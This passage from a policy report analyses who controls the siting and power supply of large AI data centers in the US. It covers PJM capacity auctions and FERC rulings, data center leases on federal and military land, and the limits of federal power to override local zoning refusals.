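PJM also faced a possible shortage of power plants, which better connection studies would not solve. Its 2025 forecast had peak demand growing by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that growth. That is about one and a half times the capacity of the AI data centers Epoch AI has counted. A newer forecast lowered the 2030 peak by only 875 MW. By August 2026, PJM said data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

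PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The auction for 2027–28 fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM needed for reliability, as FERC (2026) noted in an order on faster connections for new plants.

On January 16, 2026, the governors of all 13 PJM states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council agreed on six principles. They asked PJM to:

- hold a special "backstop" auction by September 2026 that would give new power plants 15 years of price certainty;
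- charge the cost to electricity suppliers whose new data centers had neither obtained their own new capacity nor agreed to be cut off;
- extend limits on capacity prices for two more auctions;
- improve its forecasts of demand from large customers;
- speed up studies of new power plants;
- reform its capacity market for the long term.

The governors had a legal reason to work through PJM. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a different price from the one it earned in PJM's auction. States can help new plants in other ways, but they cannot override wholesale prices that FERC has approved. The governors were therefore asking for federal help with a problem their states could not easily solve alone, even as state regulators were resisting Wright's proposal.

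PJM filed a plan for the backstop auction in the summer. On September 29 FERC accepted it but suspended it for five months and opened a hearing on cost allocation, collateral and the terms on which transmission owners could leave, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. FERC also encouraged PJM to submit a better version. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 but had to postpone, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*.

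The Energy Department then pressed FERC to make data centers pay for the new power plants they require. In an October filing, it argued that PJM should track whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, so that the costs fall on the customers responsible for them (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Many state officials also wanted data centers to pay these costs.

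By November the auction looked much less important. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW (Howland (2026), *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A drop of over 90% suggests that the original target, like the early queue in Ohio, depended heavily on projects that were never certain.

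### FERC rejects PJM's curtailment plan

PJM's second response to the shortage was a two-part plan. Under Interim Resource Adequacy Service, a large customer could connect without matching new generation but would be among the first to lose power when supply was short. Under Bring Your Own New Capacity, a customer could avoid this condition by supplying enough new capacity.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected both parts and kept only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers. The Troutman Energy Report says FERC found that the rejected proposals either appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or had not been shown to be fair. FERC said curtailing customers without matching generation intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

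The state-authority ruling fits the 2016 Supreme Court decision. States regulate utilities' sales to retail customers, and those sales include how much a customer can count on power in a shortage. States also decide what power plants their utilities build, so a rule that penalizes a customer for not providing a new plant comes close to making that decision for the states.

FERC rejected PJM's plan four months after approving SPP's interruptible service. One likely difference is that SPP offers a type of transmission service that a customer can choose to connect sooner, while PJM's plan depended more on who had supplied enough generation. FERC still allows some federal limits on a data center's power use, including in the services it created for co-located sites in PJM.

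According to RTO Insider, FERC denied a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor asked it to establish that PJM could reject large loads, but it was considering the issue in other cases.

The October decision leaves each PJM state free to require new data centers to accept power cuts during shortages, as Texas did in Senate Bill 6. But most of Texas's grid serves only Texas, while PJM serves all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. If Virginia required cuts and Ohio did not, developers might prefer Ohio, and a shortage caused partly by Ohio's data centers could still affect Virginia. The states have the authority to solve this problem, but they would have to coordinate to use it well.

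### The November filings and a more direct federal power

The main grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026, after FERC's original deadline and the full 90-day extension had passed. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

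A joint study could show that a new power plant near a data center makes some transmission upgrades unnecessary. But a joint study that takes a year would be much slower than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for studying a large customer's request. FERC will have to decide whether better planning justifies the longer wait.

FERC may get more direct authority over data centers through reliability law. In July 2026 it told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, to address the risks from large computing sites. On October 21 NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of regulated company for owners and operators of those sites. FERC's reliability authority covers all users of the high-voltage grid, including those in Texas. If FERC approves the categories, data center companies could have to follow federal standards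 themselves and be fined for violations. The standards would govern how a site operates on the grid, but states would still decide whether it can be built.

### Who decides for a 300 MW data center

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW data center in a PJM state, away from any power plant. By the earlier conversion, it would hold about 60,000 to 120,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators. The table shows who makes the main decisions as of early December 2026, excluding emergency orders.

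| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the site can be a data center | The city or county, under state law |
| Which company may sell it electricity | The state |
| Retail price, minimum charges and collateral | The state commission, usually on the utility's proposal |
| Whether local lines can carry 300 MW | The utility that owns them |
| Whether the wider grid can carry it | PJM |
| What rules the transmission studies must follow | PJM and the transmission owners propose them; FERC approves or replaces them |
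| Where new transmission lines can go | Usually the state |
| How transmission costs are divided among utilities | FERC, through PJM's tariff |
| How a utility's share is divided among its retail customers | The state commission |
| How much generating capacity PJM must buy | PJM, under rules that FERC approves |
| Which power plants get built | Developers and utilities, with state approval |
| How much demand to cut in a shortage | PJM |
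| Which retail customers lose power first | The utility, under state rules |

The developer first asks the utility for service. The utility studies its own lines and tells PJM about the new demand, and PJM checks the effect on the rest of the grid. If they find that the site needs a new substation and a regional line, the utility plans the substation and PJM plans the line. Building the line may require approval from more than one state. Meanwhile, the developer negotiates a retail contract on terms that the state commission has approved.

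If the utility takes too long to complete the transmission study or treats the site worse than similar ones, the developer may be able to complain to FERC. FERC could order a new study, but it has not claimed the power to make the county rezone the land or the state commission approve the contract.

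## Data centers on public land and military bases

A county that can block a data center on private farmland by refusing to rezone it usually has no such power on federal land. The Trump administration has offered developers sites on military bases, at nuclear research centers and in the western desert. The offers cover thousands of acres, but none of the main projects had clearly started construction by early December 2026.

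### Executive Order 14318

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work such as training and inference, and to the power plants, transmission lines, gas pipelines and chip factories they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of demand, it protects national security, or a cabinet secretary selects it.

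Most of the order concerns federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as granting a lease, before taking them. The order tells agencies to look for "categorical exclusions", which let classes of action with little environmental effect skip a detailed study. Federal loans and grants that cover less than half of a project's cost will not normally trigger a study. The Army must consider whether data centers need their own general permit for work in wetlands, and wildlife agencies must review ten years of common construction activities together.

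These changes do little for a data center on private land that needs no federal approval, but they matter more on federal land, where the lease is a federal decision. The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites to developers, and the Defense Department to competitively lease suitable land on its bases.

The order eases only federal rules. It does not override zoning codes, state permits or utility tariffs, and agencies must carry it out within existing law. It directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up permitting by changing its air and water rules, which could affect permits that states issue under those rules, but states can generally keep stricter requirements.

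President Biden's order of January 2025, which Trump's order revoked, had also told the Energy and Defense departments to find federal sites for AI data centers, but it required developers to bring enough new clean power to match their demand. Trump's order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power and leaves out wind and solar.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department owns large tracts of land left over from the nuclear weapons program. In April 2025 it listed 16 possible data center sites and hoped to have the first ones operating by the end of 2027. The day after Trump signed the order, the department chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

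The department had issued solicitations for all four sites by early 2026, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). Doran, Morton and colleagues, the Perkins Coie lawyers who wrote it, doubt that the sites will open as quickly as the government wants. The department has to weigh its own need for the land, any contamination, and the interests of nearby communities and tribes before it can sign a lease. A developer still bidding in early 2026 had less than two years to win a lease, complete the reviews and build, so the 2027 target looks very ambitious.

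The largest proposal is for a site that was not among the four. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, wants to build a 10 GW campus on and around a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Its capacity would be about half the combined capacity of the AI data centers Epoch AI has counted. Any part of the campus on neighboring private land would still be subject to ordinary state and local rules.

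### A data center in place of a solar farm

The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West. In June 2026 it approved the first data center on that land, an 80-acre project called Townsite near Las Vegas. The site is inside the limits of Boulder City, Nevada, which had already voted not to approve the project on city-owned land (Groetzinger 2026, *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*). The developer then turned to federal land.

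The Bureau approved Townsite by amending a right-of-way, or permission to use public land, that it had granted in 2023 for a solar farm. The amendment let the developer replace the solar panels with a data center, a substation, batteries and biodiesel generators. The Bureau relied on the solar farm's environmental review and took no public comment.

Skylar Capital Management proposed the data center, which would draw 167 MW, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Challenges Public Lands Data Center in Nevada* (2026). By the earlier conversion, it could run about 33,000 to 67,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators. The Center, the Sierra Club and several residents appealed on July 27, and Boulder City was preparing its own appeal.

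On September 1 the Interior Board of Land Appeals, the department's tribunal, stopped the project before construction began. It found that the opponents would probably succeed in showing that the approval was unlawful without a review of the data center itself, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026). A few weeks later the Bureau asked permission to withdraw its approval and reconsider the application. The project was still under legal and environmental scrutiny on December 2, according to KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

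Boulder City's refusal only moved the project onto federal land, where federal environmental law delayed it. The Bureau can still do a proper review and approve the project again. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how thorough such a review must be, so a second approval would be harder to overturn.

### Does the Bureau have the right kind of permit?

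The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, argues more broadly that the Bureau can't use a right-of-way for a data center at all, an objection that a new review would not resolve. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 allows rights-of-way for uses including water systems, pipelines, electricity, communications, roads and railroads, with a general category for other systems or facilities in the public interest. Groetzinger, who works at the Center, says a building full of servers mainly benefits private industry, and that the Bureau normally uses leases for commercial projects such as marinas and equipment yards.

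Groetzinger reports that by late October the Bureau had not formally decided whether data centers are a lawful use of public land, and its request to reconsider Townsite left that question open.

Solar farms and pipelines on public land also earn private profits, so the point about private benefit is fairly weak. A better argument is that the listed uses are mostly networks that cross land or connect to something beyond it, while a data center is a building that could go almost anywhere. The Bureau might reply that a data center is part of a communications system. A judge would decide which interpretation is better without deferring to the Bureau.

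Even if Groetzinger is right, the Bureau could probably switch to leases. Its leasing rules generally require public notice and competitive bidding, so the process would be slower and more open. The choice affects many projects, because the Bureau has received at least 16 more applications, including one for a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho.

### Leases on military bases

A federal law, 10 U.S.C. § 2667, lets the military lease out land that it wants to keep but isn't fully using. The company leasing the land pays to build and run its project there, and the military gets rent or something of equal value, such as new buildings.

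In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five bases for data centers that would reach at least 100 MW. One of the bases, Davis-Monthan, is in Tucson, where two months earlier the city council had refused to supply water to Project Blue. Private companies would own the data centers and use them mostly for commercial customers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. The Air Force does not promise to use them itself.

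The Army began with four installations: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. DefenseScoop reported that the Army offered 50-year leases and wanted to "maximize" its financial return. In March 2026, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. Neither lease appeared to be final in late November.

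On November 19 the Army made a broader offer covering nine installations in nine states, including Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Sierra Army Depot in California and Tooele Army Depot in Utah. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg are on the list again, which suggests the first round produced no deal at either. The new leases would last 25 years with a possible extension, and companies have until January 18, 2027, to submit proposals (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

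This table lists the main named projects on federal land, including a Navy site in San Diego. A dash means no firm figure or company has emerged.

| Project | Federal owner | Acres | Power | Company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy Department, in part | – | 10 GW | SB Energy | Proposed |
| Townsite, Nevada | Bureau of Land Management | 80 | 167 MW | Skylar Capital Management | Approved in June, halted in September |
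| Near Twin Falls, Idaho | Bureau of Land Management | 3,700 | – | – | Application under consideration |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | 1,384 | – | Carlyle | Lease talks; Army wants first operations by September 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | Army | 1,201 | – | CyrusOne | Lease talks; Army wants first operations by September 2029 |
| NAVWAR, San Diego | Navy | 70 for the whole campus | 400 MW | Manchester Financial Group and Edgemoor | One option in a redevelopment plan |

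### Why the Army wants power plants

Under the Army's November offer, a company can propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject a proposal for a data center alone. J News Network reports that the Army will consider gas turbines, fuel cells, hydrogen, advanced nuclear reactors, batteries, and solar power combined with a source that can run on demand.

The main reason is to keep the base running when the grid fails. The developer must be able to restore the base's power within an hour and sustain it for at least 14 days. The Army's previous round sought only power plants, which had to supply the base on their own during outages of more than four hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to operate for three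 months without outside supplies. Fourteen days is only about a sixth of that, but the Army does not pay for the plant.

The requirement also keeps the data center from adding a huge load to a grid that may take years to serve it. A site with its own power plant avoids most of the utility commission's control but depends on air permits, as xAI's turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi showed.

Developers may find the terms hard to meet. By the earlier estimate, a company that signed a lease in 2027 and then ordered large gas turbines from GE Vernova would get them around 2031. The company would then have about 21 years left in the initial lease to recover the cost.

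Some of these data centers might run the government's own AI. The Army's first choice is a hardened, physically isolated campus built for Top Secret work, and its second is a large commercial AI site. A secure campus on a base with its own power plant would be harder for a state to influence than almost any other data center, although the plant would still need an air permit.

### Why local zoning often fails

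The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A city therefore can't apply its zoning to the federal government's own buildings unless Congress consents. A private company that leases federal land has less protection from state and local law, and how much depends partly on the kind of jurisdiction the federal government has over the parcel.

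| Jurisdiction | Who makes the law | What it means for a private data center |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | The federal government, because the state gave up nearly all its authority | Local zoning and most newer state laws don't apply unless Congress allows them |
| Concurrent | Both | State law applies unless it conflicts with federal law |
| Proprietary | Mainly the state; the federal government is the landowner | State law applies unless it conflicts with federal law |

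The federal government holds most Bureau of Land Management land under proprietary jurisdiction. Jurisdiction over military bases varies, and it can differ between parcels of a single base depending on when the government acquired each one. Since 1940, the government has gained exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction over newly acquired land only if it formally accepts that jurisdiction.

Even on federally owned land where state law generally applies, a local government may be unable to forbid a use that the federal government has approved. In *Ventura County v. Gulf Oil* (1979), a California county tried to require a local permit for oil drilling in a national forest, where Gulf had a federal lease. The federal appeals court for the West Coast held that the county could not prohibit the drilling, even temporarily. The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion.

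States have more power to control environmental harm. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit for a mine on national forest land. The Court assumed that the state could not decide how the land was used, but held that it could limit the damage from whatever use the federal government allowed. The main purpose of zoning is to choose between uses, which the Court assumed states cannot do on federal land.

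A city could still argue that its zoning applies to a data center on a military base. Congress passed the oil leasing law in the Ventura case because it wanted companies to produce oil on federal land. The military leasing law doesn't mention data centers, so a judge might be less willing to find that a lease for a mostly commercial one overrides local zoning. Army leases also require the developer to follow all applicable state and local laws, according to Doran and colleagues, but that helps a city only if its zoning counts as applicable.

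### What states can still control

**Electricity.** A utility that sells power to a private data center on a base is making a retail sale, so state rules on minimum charges, collateral and service territories should apply, though this could be disputed where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction. Congress also requires federal agencies to follow state utility law when they buy electricity, with some exceptions. The Air Force told bidders in regulated markets to show how local utilities would support their projects, so it does not expect data centers on these bases to bypass the utilities.

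A developer on federal land generally needs a state water right or a local water supplier. The federal government's own water rights on a base would probably not cover a commercial data center, because in *United States v. New Mexico* (1978) the Supreme Court limited such rights to the water needed for the main purpose for which the land was reserved. The Army has also made conflict less likely by telling developers to avoid aquifers and to use no more water than they replace.

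**Air and water pollution.** The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act require even federal facilities to follow state rules and obtain state permits. The president can exempt a federal agency's own source of air pollution from many requirements, for up to a year at a time, if doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the country. As written, that exemption doesn't cover turbines owned by a private company. Private ownership keeps a project off the military's budget, but it also makes the project easier for the state to regulate.

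**Siting on Bureau land.** The 1976 land law requires the holder of a right-of-way to meet any state standards for siting, construction and environmental protection that are stricter than the federal ones. A statewide data center standard might therefore apply to a project like Townsite. Boulder City's zoning may not count, since the law refers to state standards.

Congress lets state and local governments tax a company's interest in leased military land, so it may still owe property tax if it builds a data center on a base.

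### San Diego and the Navy

A Navy redevelopment project in San Diego shows how these powers would work together. The Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) has an aging 70-acre campus between the airport and Old Town. In 2024 the Navy chose Manchester Financial Group and Edgemoor to redevelop it. The companies would build new offices, laboratories and warehouses for the Navy, and in exchange could develop the rest of the land. The environmental review had considered up to 10,000 homes, according to Axios' *Navy picks Manchester (again) for NAVWAR project* (2024).

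On October 15, 2026, public records, rather than a federal announcement, revealed that Manchester's firm had been talking to local energy utilities about a 400 MW data center at the NAVWAR site (Elmer, 2026, *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site*). The link to President Trump came 11 days later, when *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) reported his support for using such land. Leasing base land to data centers had been federal policy since the July 2025 order.

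The Navy and the developers say they have made no final decision (Nieberg, 2026, *As Navy takes heat over San Diego data center pitch*). The developers have promised that housing will be a major part of the project either way, but there would be little room for both housing and a data center. At the roughly 2 MW per acre that Townsite would use, a 400 MW data center would need about 190 acres, nearly three times the whole campus, so the developers would have to build upward.

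Mayor Todd Gloria proposed a temporary ban on large data centers. Voice of San Diego's *Trump Wants Data Centers on Military Land* (2026) predicted that the council would pass it on October 27 but said it would do almost nothing to stop the one proposed for Navy land. The Ventura County decision, which binds federal trial courts in California, rejected temporary prohibitions as well as permanent ones. If the Navy sold the land instead of leasing it, the city's zoning would apply as usual.

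The city's other options vary in strength:

- **Environmental review.** The U.S. Navy has said it must finish an environmental impact statement before the project can start. A study of 10,000 homes would not cover a data center that uses 400 MW, and the Townsite ruling shows the risk of trying to reuse one. The city can comment and sue, but this would mainly gain it time.
- **Air permits.** San Diego County does not meet the federal ozone standard, so a major new source of pollution there must pay for reductions elsewhere. The county air district would have to permit the backup generators. If the developer built gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, the permit would be much harder to get. This is probably the strongest local control.
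- **Electricity.** The request equals about 8% of the highest demand the local utility has recorded. It would probably need major grid upgrades, and the state utility commission would have a say in who pays for them. The commission could make the project slower and more expensive but would have trouble refusing service outright.
- **Water.** The city owns the water utility, but the campus is inside the city, so it can't refuse as freely as Tucson did. San Diego's mild climate also makes it easier to cool chips without evaporating water.

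A city can also gain control by contract. In 1992 the Navy signed a development agreement that gave San Diego a role in reviewing redevelopment plans for the Broadway Complex, another Navy property in the city, on the downtown waterfront. Manchester later won that project too. The Navy might accept a similar agreement for NAVWAR if it wants local support, but the city has no obvious way to force the Navy to sign one.

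San Diego's four Democratic members of Congress have said they will introduce a bill to block the NAVWAR data center unless the local government consents (Horton 2026, *San Diego congressional Democrats vow legislation to block NAVWAR data center*). The bill would give the city the veto it lacks under zoning law. A separate bill from Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, would ban data centers on all federal land. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could veto either bill.

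Other military communities have similar concerns. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reports that a potential data center near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska would take over part of a military recreation area. Some local leaders are reluctant to fight such projects because their communities have traditionally supported the military.

### How much compute is at stake

Federal land has so far added almost nothing to the country's AI computing power. Townsite stopped before construction, the two developers the Army selected were still negotiating, and NAVWAR had no approved plan. If developers built Townsite and the NAVWAR data center in full, their combined 567 MW would equal about 3% of the 19.6 GW at the AI data centers Epoch AI has counted. AEP Ohio alone has signed contracts for about 30 times the two projects' capacity.

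Adding the Portsmouth campus would bring the figure to about 10.6 GW, over half of Epoch's total, though nearly all of that depends on one company's proposal. The two Army parcels at Fort Bliss and Dugway could hold more than 5 GW at Townsite's density, not counting the space for power plants.

The federal government has far more land than AI companies could use, so the supply of power will largely determine how much they build on it. A developer at Fort Bragg that needs gas turbines joins the same waiting list as one on a private site in Ohio. If it also wants to use the local grid, it still has to deal with the utility and the state commission.

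## Whether Congress or the president can override a local refusal

On private land, no current federal law gives a data center developer a general way around a county's refusal to rezone. Congress could almost certainly create one, because its power over interstate commerce covers data centers that sell computing nationwide and lets it preempt, or displace, local zoning for them. It could let a federal agency approve a project and bar the county from enforcing its zoning against it, though the Trump administration has not so far asked for such a law. Congress could not order a county council to approve the project, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) and *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can't command state and local governments to carry out federal policy.

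### The administration's own position

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, to clear away state AI laws that he considers burdensome. Section 8 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required two White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting such laws. Their draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms." Under that exception, the draft could still propose a federal deadline for deciding all large building permits, for example, which would weaken a county's power to delay projects.

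The exemption covers only the proposed law. The order also creates a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It doesn't define "state AI law", so the task force could argue that a data center moratorium is one.

The task force would still need a legal ground for suing. The order suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A moratorium that treats local and out-of-state companies alike would be hard to overturn on that ground.

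The White House's later legislative recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), are clearer about zoning. The framework asks Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws, but not state zoning laws or state authority over where AI infrastructure goes. It also asks for faster federal permits for on-site power plants and for protection for households from higher electricity bills.

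The framework does not list water supply or electricity contracts among the powers states would keep. It would also preempt state laws that conflict with the national strategy for "global AI dominance." A developer could cite that phrase against New York's pause, which relies on environmental permits rather than zoning. A court would probably give more weight to the specific exemption for siting, but Congress would first have to enact that exemption.

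Trump has tried persuasion. In August 2026 he urged communities to accept data centers for the jobs and tax revenue (St. George, *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*, 2026). On August 31 he wrote that places that refused them would "end up being backwards and poor" (quoted in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers*, 2026). This doesn't seem to have worked. In a poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier (reported in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026).

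### What Congress did in 2026

The best-known bills of 2026 would protect local refusals or make data centers pay more. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill in June to protect local zoning decisions on data centers and shield towns from developers' lawsuits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). The bill could help townships like Monroe, New Jersey, which faces a $300 million claim, but it could not remove every risk, because a statute can't take away a landowner's constitutional right to compensation.

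Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that calls for a 2,500-foot buffer around homes, according to TechRadar's *A step too far?*. The proposal is a House resolution, so it would not become law even if the House adopted it.

In September the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers cover the cost of their electricity (News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026)). The requirement is weak, because regulators could consider the rule and then decline to adopt it. A Senate Democrat blocked the bill for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

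Congress passed one major law that affects data centers, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law speeds up federal reviews of pipelines, power lines and other projects, and its supporters say it will make data centers pay for the energy they use. Oregon's two Democratic senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public land, but Republicans blocked votes on such amendments, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

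The act's main provisions don't override local zoning for data centers, but they do weaken lawsuits that opponents use to block the infrastructure a data center needs. Courts can no longer halt a project because an agency's environmental review was inadequate, and can only order the agency to update the review while construction continues, according to Plumer and Diaz (2026), in *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*. A county could still refuse to rezone land for a data center, but its residents would find it harder to stop a gas pipeline that would supply one in a neighboring county.

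### Cell towers, gas pipelines and power lines

If Congress did want to override local refusals, it could copy one of three existing laws. The mildest is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves decisions on cell towers with local governments but sets limits:

- They can't prohibit wireless service, either openly or in effect, or unreasonably favor one provider over a competitor.
- They must decide within a reasonable time. The Federal Communications Commission later set this at 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower.
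- They must refuse in writing and support the refusal with substantial evidence.
- They can't refuse because of the health or environmental effects of radio emissions if the tower meets federal limits.

A company that thinks a city has broken these rules can sue, and judges often order the city to issue the permit. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to set deadlines. In *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), it held that a city must give its reasons at about the same time as its refusal.

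The rule against prohibiting service would be hard to adapt to data centers. A cell tower has to be near the phones it serves, so a company can show that a refusal leaves a gap in coverage. But a data center can serve customers hundreds of miles away, and one town's ban hardly affects the national supply of computing. The deadlines and the evidence requirement would be easier to adapt, and would make it riskier for a council to refuse a permit simply because residents dislike data centers.

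Congress left localities less power over interstate gas pipelines. Since 1947, the Natural Gas Act has allowed a company with a certificate from FERC to take the land it needs by eminent domain, paying the owner compensation. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5-4 that this power extends to state-owned land.

Under this law, the federal government can override a town's refusal to allow a single building. Myersville, Maryland, refused to approve a compressor station, which keeps gas moving through a pipeline, but FERC approved it in December 2012, and a federal appeals court upheld FERC's approval in 2015. States can still block pipelines by refusing a water-quality certification under the Clean Water Act. New York did this to the Constitution Pipeline in 2016, and the developers abandoned the project in 2020, though one of them later tried to revive it.

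The federal government has less power to override a state's refusal of a power line. A 2005 law lets the Energy Department designate corridors where the grid is short of transmission. FERC could approve a line in one of those corridors if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year, which FERC interpreted to include rejecting the line. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a state that rejects a line within the year has not withheld approval. Another appeals court threw out the first corridors in 2011, partly because the department had not consulted the states properly.

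Congress amended the law in 2021 so that FERC can also act after a state refuses. But FERC had not approved any lines this way in the law's first 20 years. The December 2026 act further expands federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026).

Here is roughly how each model might work for data centers:

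| Model | What could happen to a county's refusal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cell towers | A judge overturns it if the county missed the deadline or lacked evidence | Developers must sue county by county |
| Gas pipelines | A federal permit replaces local approval, and the developer may be able to take land | States could still refuse air or water permits |
| Power lines | A federal agency reconsiders the project after a refusal or a long delay | The process is slow, and courts interpret the override narrowly |

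The case for federal siting is also weaker for data centers than for pipelines and power lines. A pipeline or power line has to cross every state between its two ends, so a single refusal can block it, but a data center developer can usually look for another site. Congress might still act if refusals became so common that few good sites remained.

A developer with a federal siting permit would still need electricity and water on terms set by state and local governments. Congress would have to override much more state law than zoning to guarantee that a data center could open.

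### Emergency powers over electricity

The president already has some emergency powers. On January 20, 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to recommend any use of eminent domain or the Defense Production Act they thought necessary. The declaration didn't create any new power over zoning, so an agency would need authority under an existing statute to override a local zoning decision.

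In January 2026, the Energy Department used Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to let Texas's grid operator call on data centers' generators. The section also lets the Energy Secretary order temporary grid connections during a war or an energy emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

The Trump administration has used this power mainly to keep old power plants open. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the administration ordered it to stay available, and it renewed the order repeatedly. The plant's main owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September. The department issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Colorado and Indiana. Michigan and other opponents challenged the Campbell orders in court, arguing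 that there was no real emergency.

Section 202(c) doesn't cover land use, and an order to run a power plant doesn't give anyone permission to build a data center. The section might matter more once a data center is open, because if a state cut off the data center's electricity, the secretary could try to order the utility to reconnect it. But the section exists to relieve shortages, and connecting a large customer usually makes a shortage worse, so the secretary would need a good justification for the order.

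### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broader, letting the president allocate materials, services and facilities and require companies to put defense-related orders ahead of others. The government can also make loans and purchases to expand production. The president could use the act to move a data center's order for gas turbines to the front of the queue, or possibly to reserve computing power in an existing data center, but neither step would rezone farmland for a new one.

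The act once allowed the president to requisition property and condemn land, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. When President Truman tried to seize steel mills without using any such statute, the Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). A president who tried to override zoning without authority from Congress would face the same objection.

In March 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the act to order the oil company Sable Offshore to restart a California pipeline system that had been idle since a spill in 2015. The Justice Department had concluded that such an order could override state restrictions. California challenged the order in court.

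If courts accept that argument, the administration could try to order a company to open a finished data center that lacked a state permit. Ordering a company to build a new one on land where the county forbids it would be a much bigger step. The pipeline already existed and could deliver fuel right away, while a data center takes a year or more to build. The act also protects companies from damages and penalties when they obey an order, but it doesn't mention building permits.

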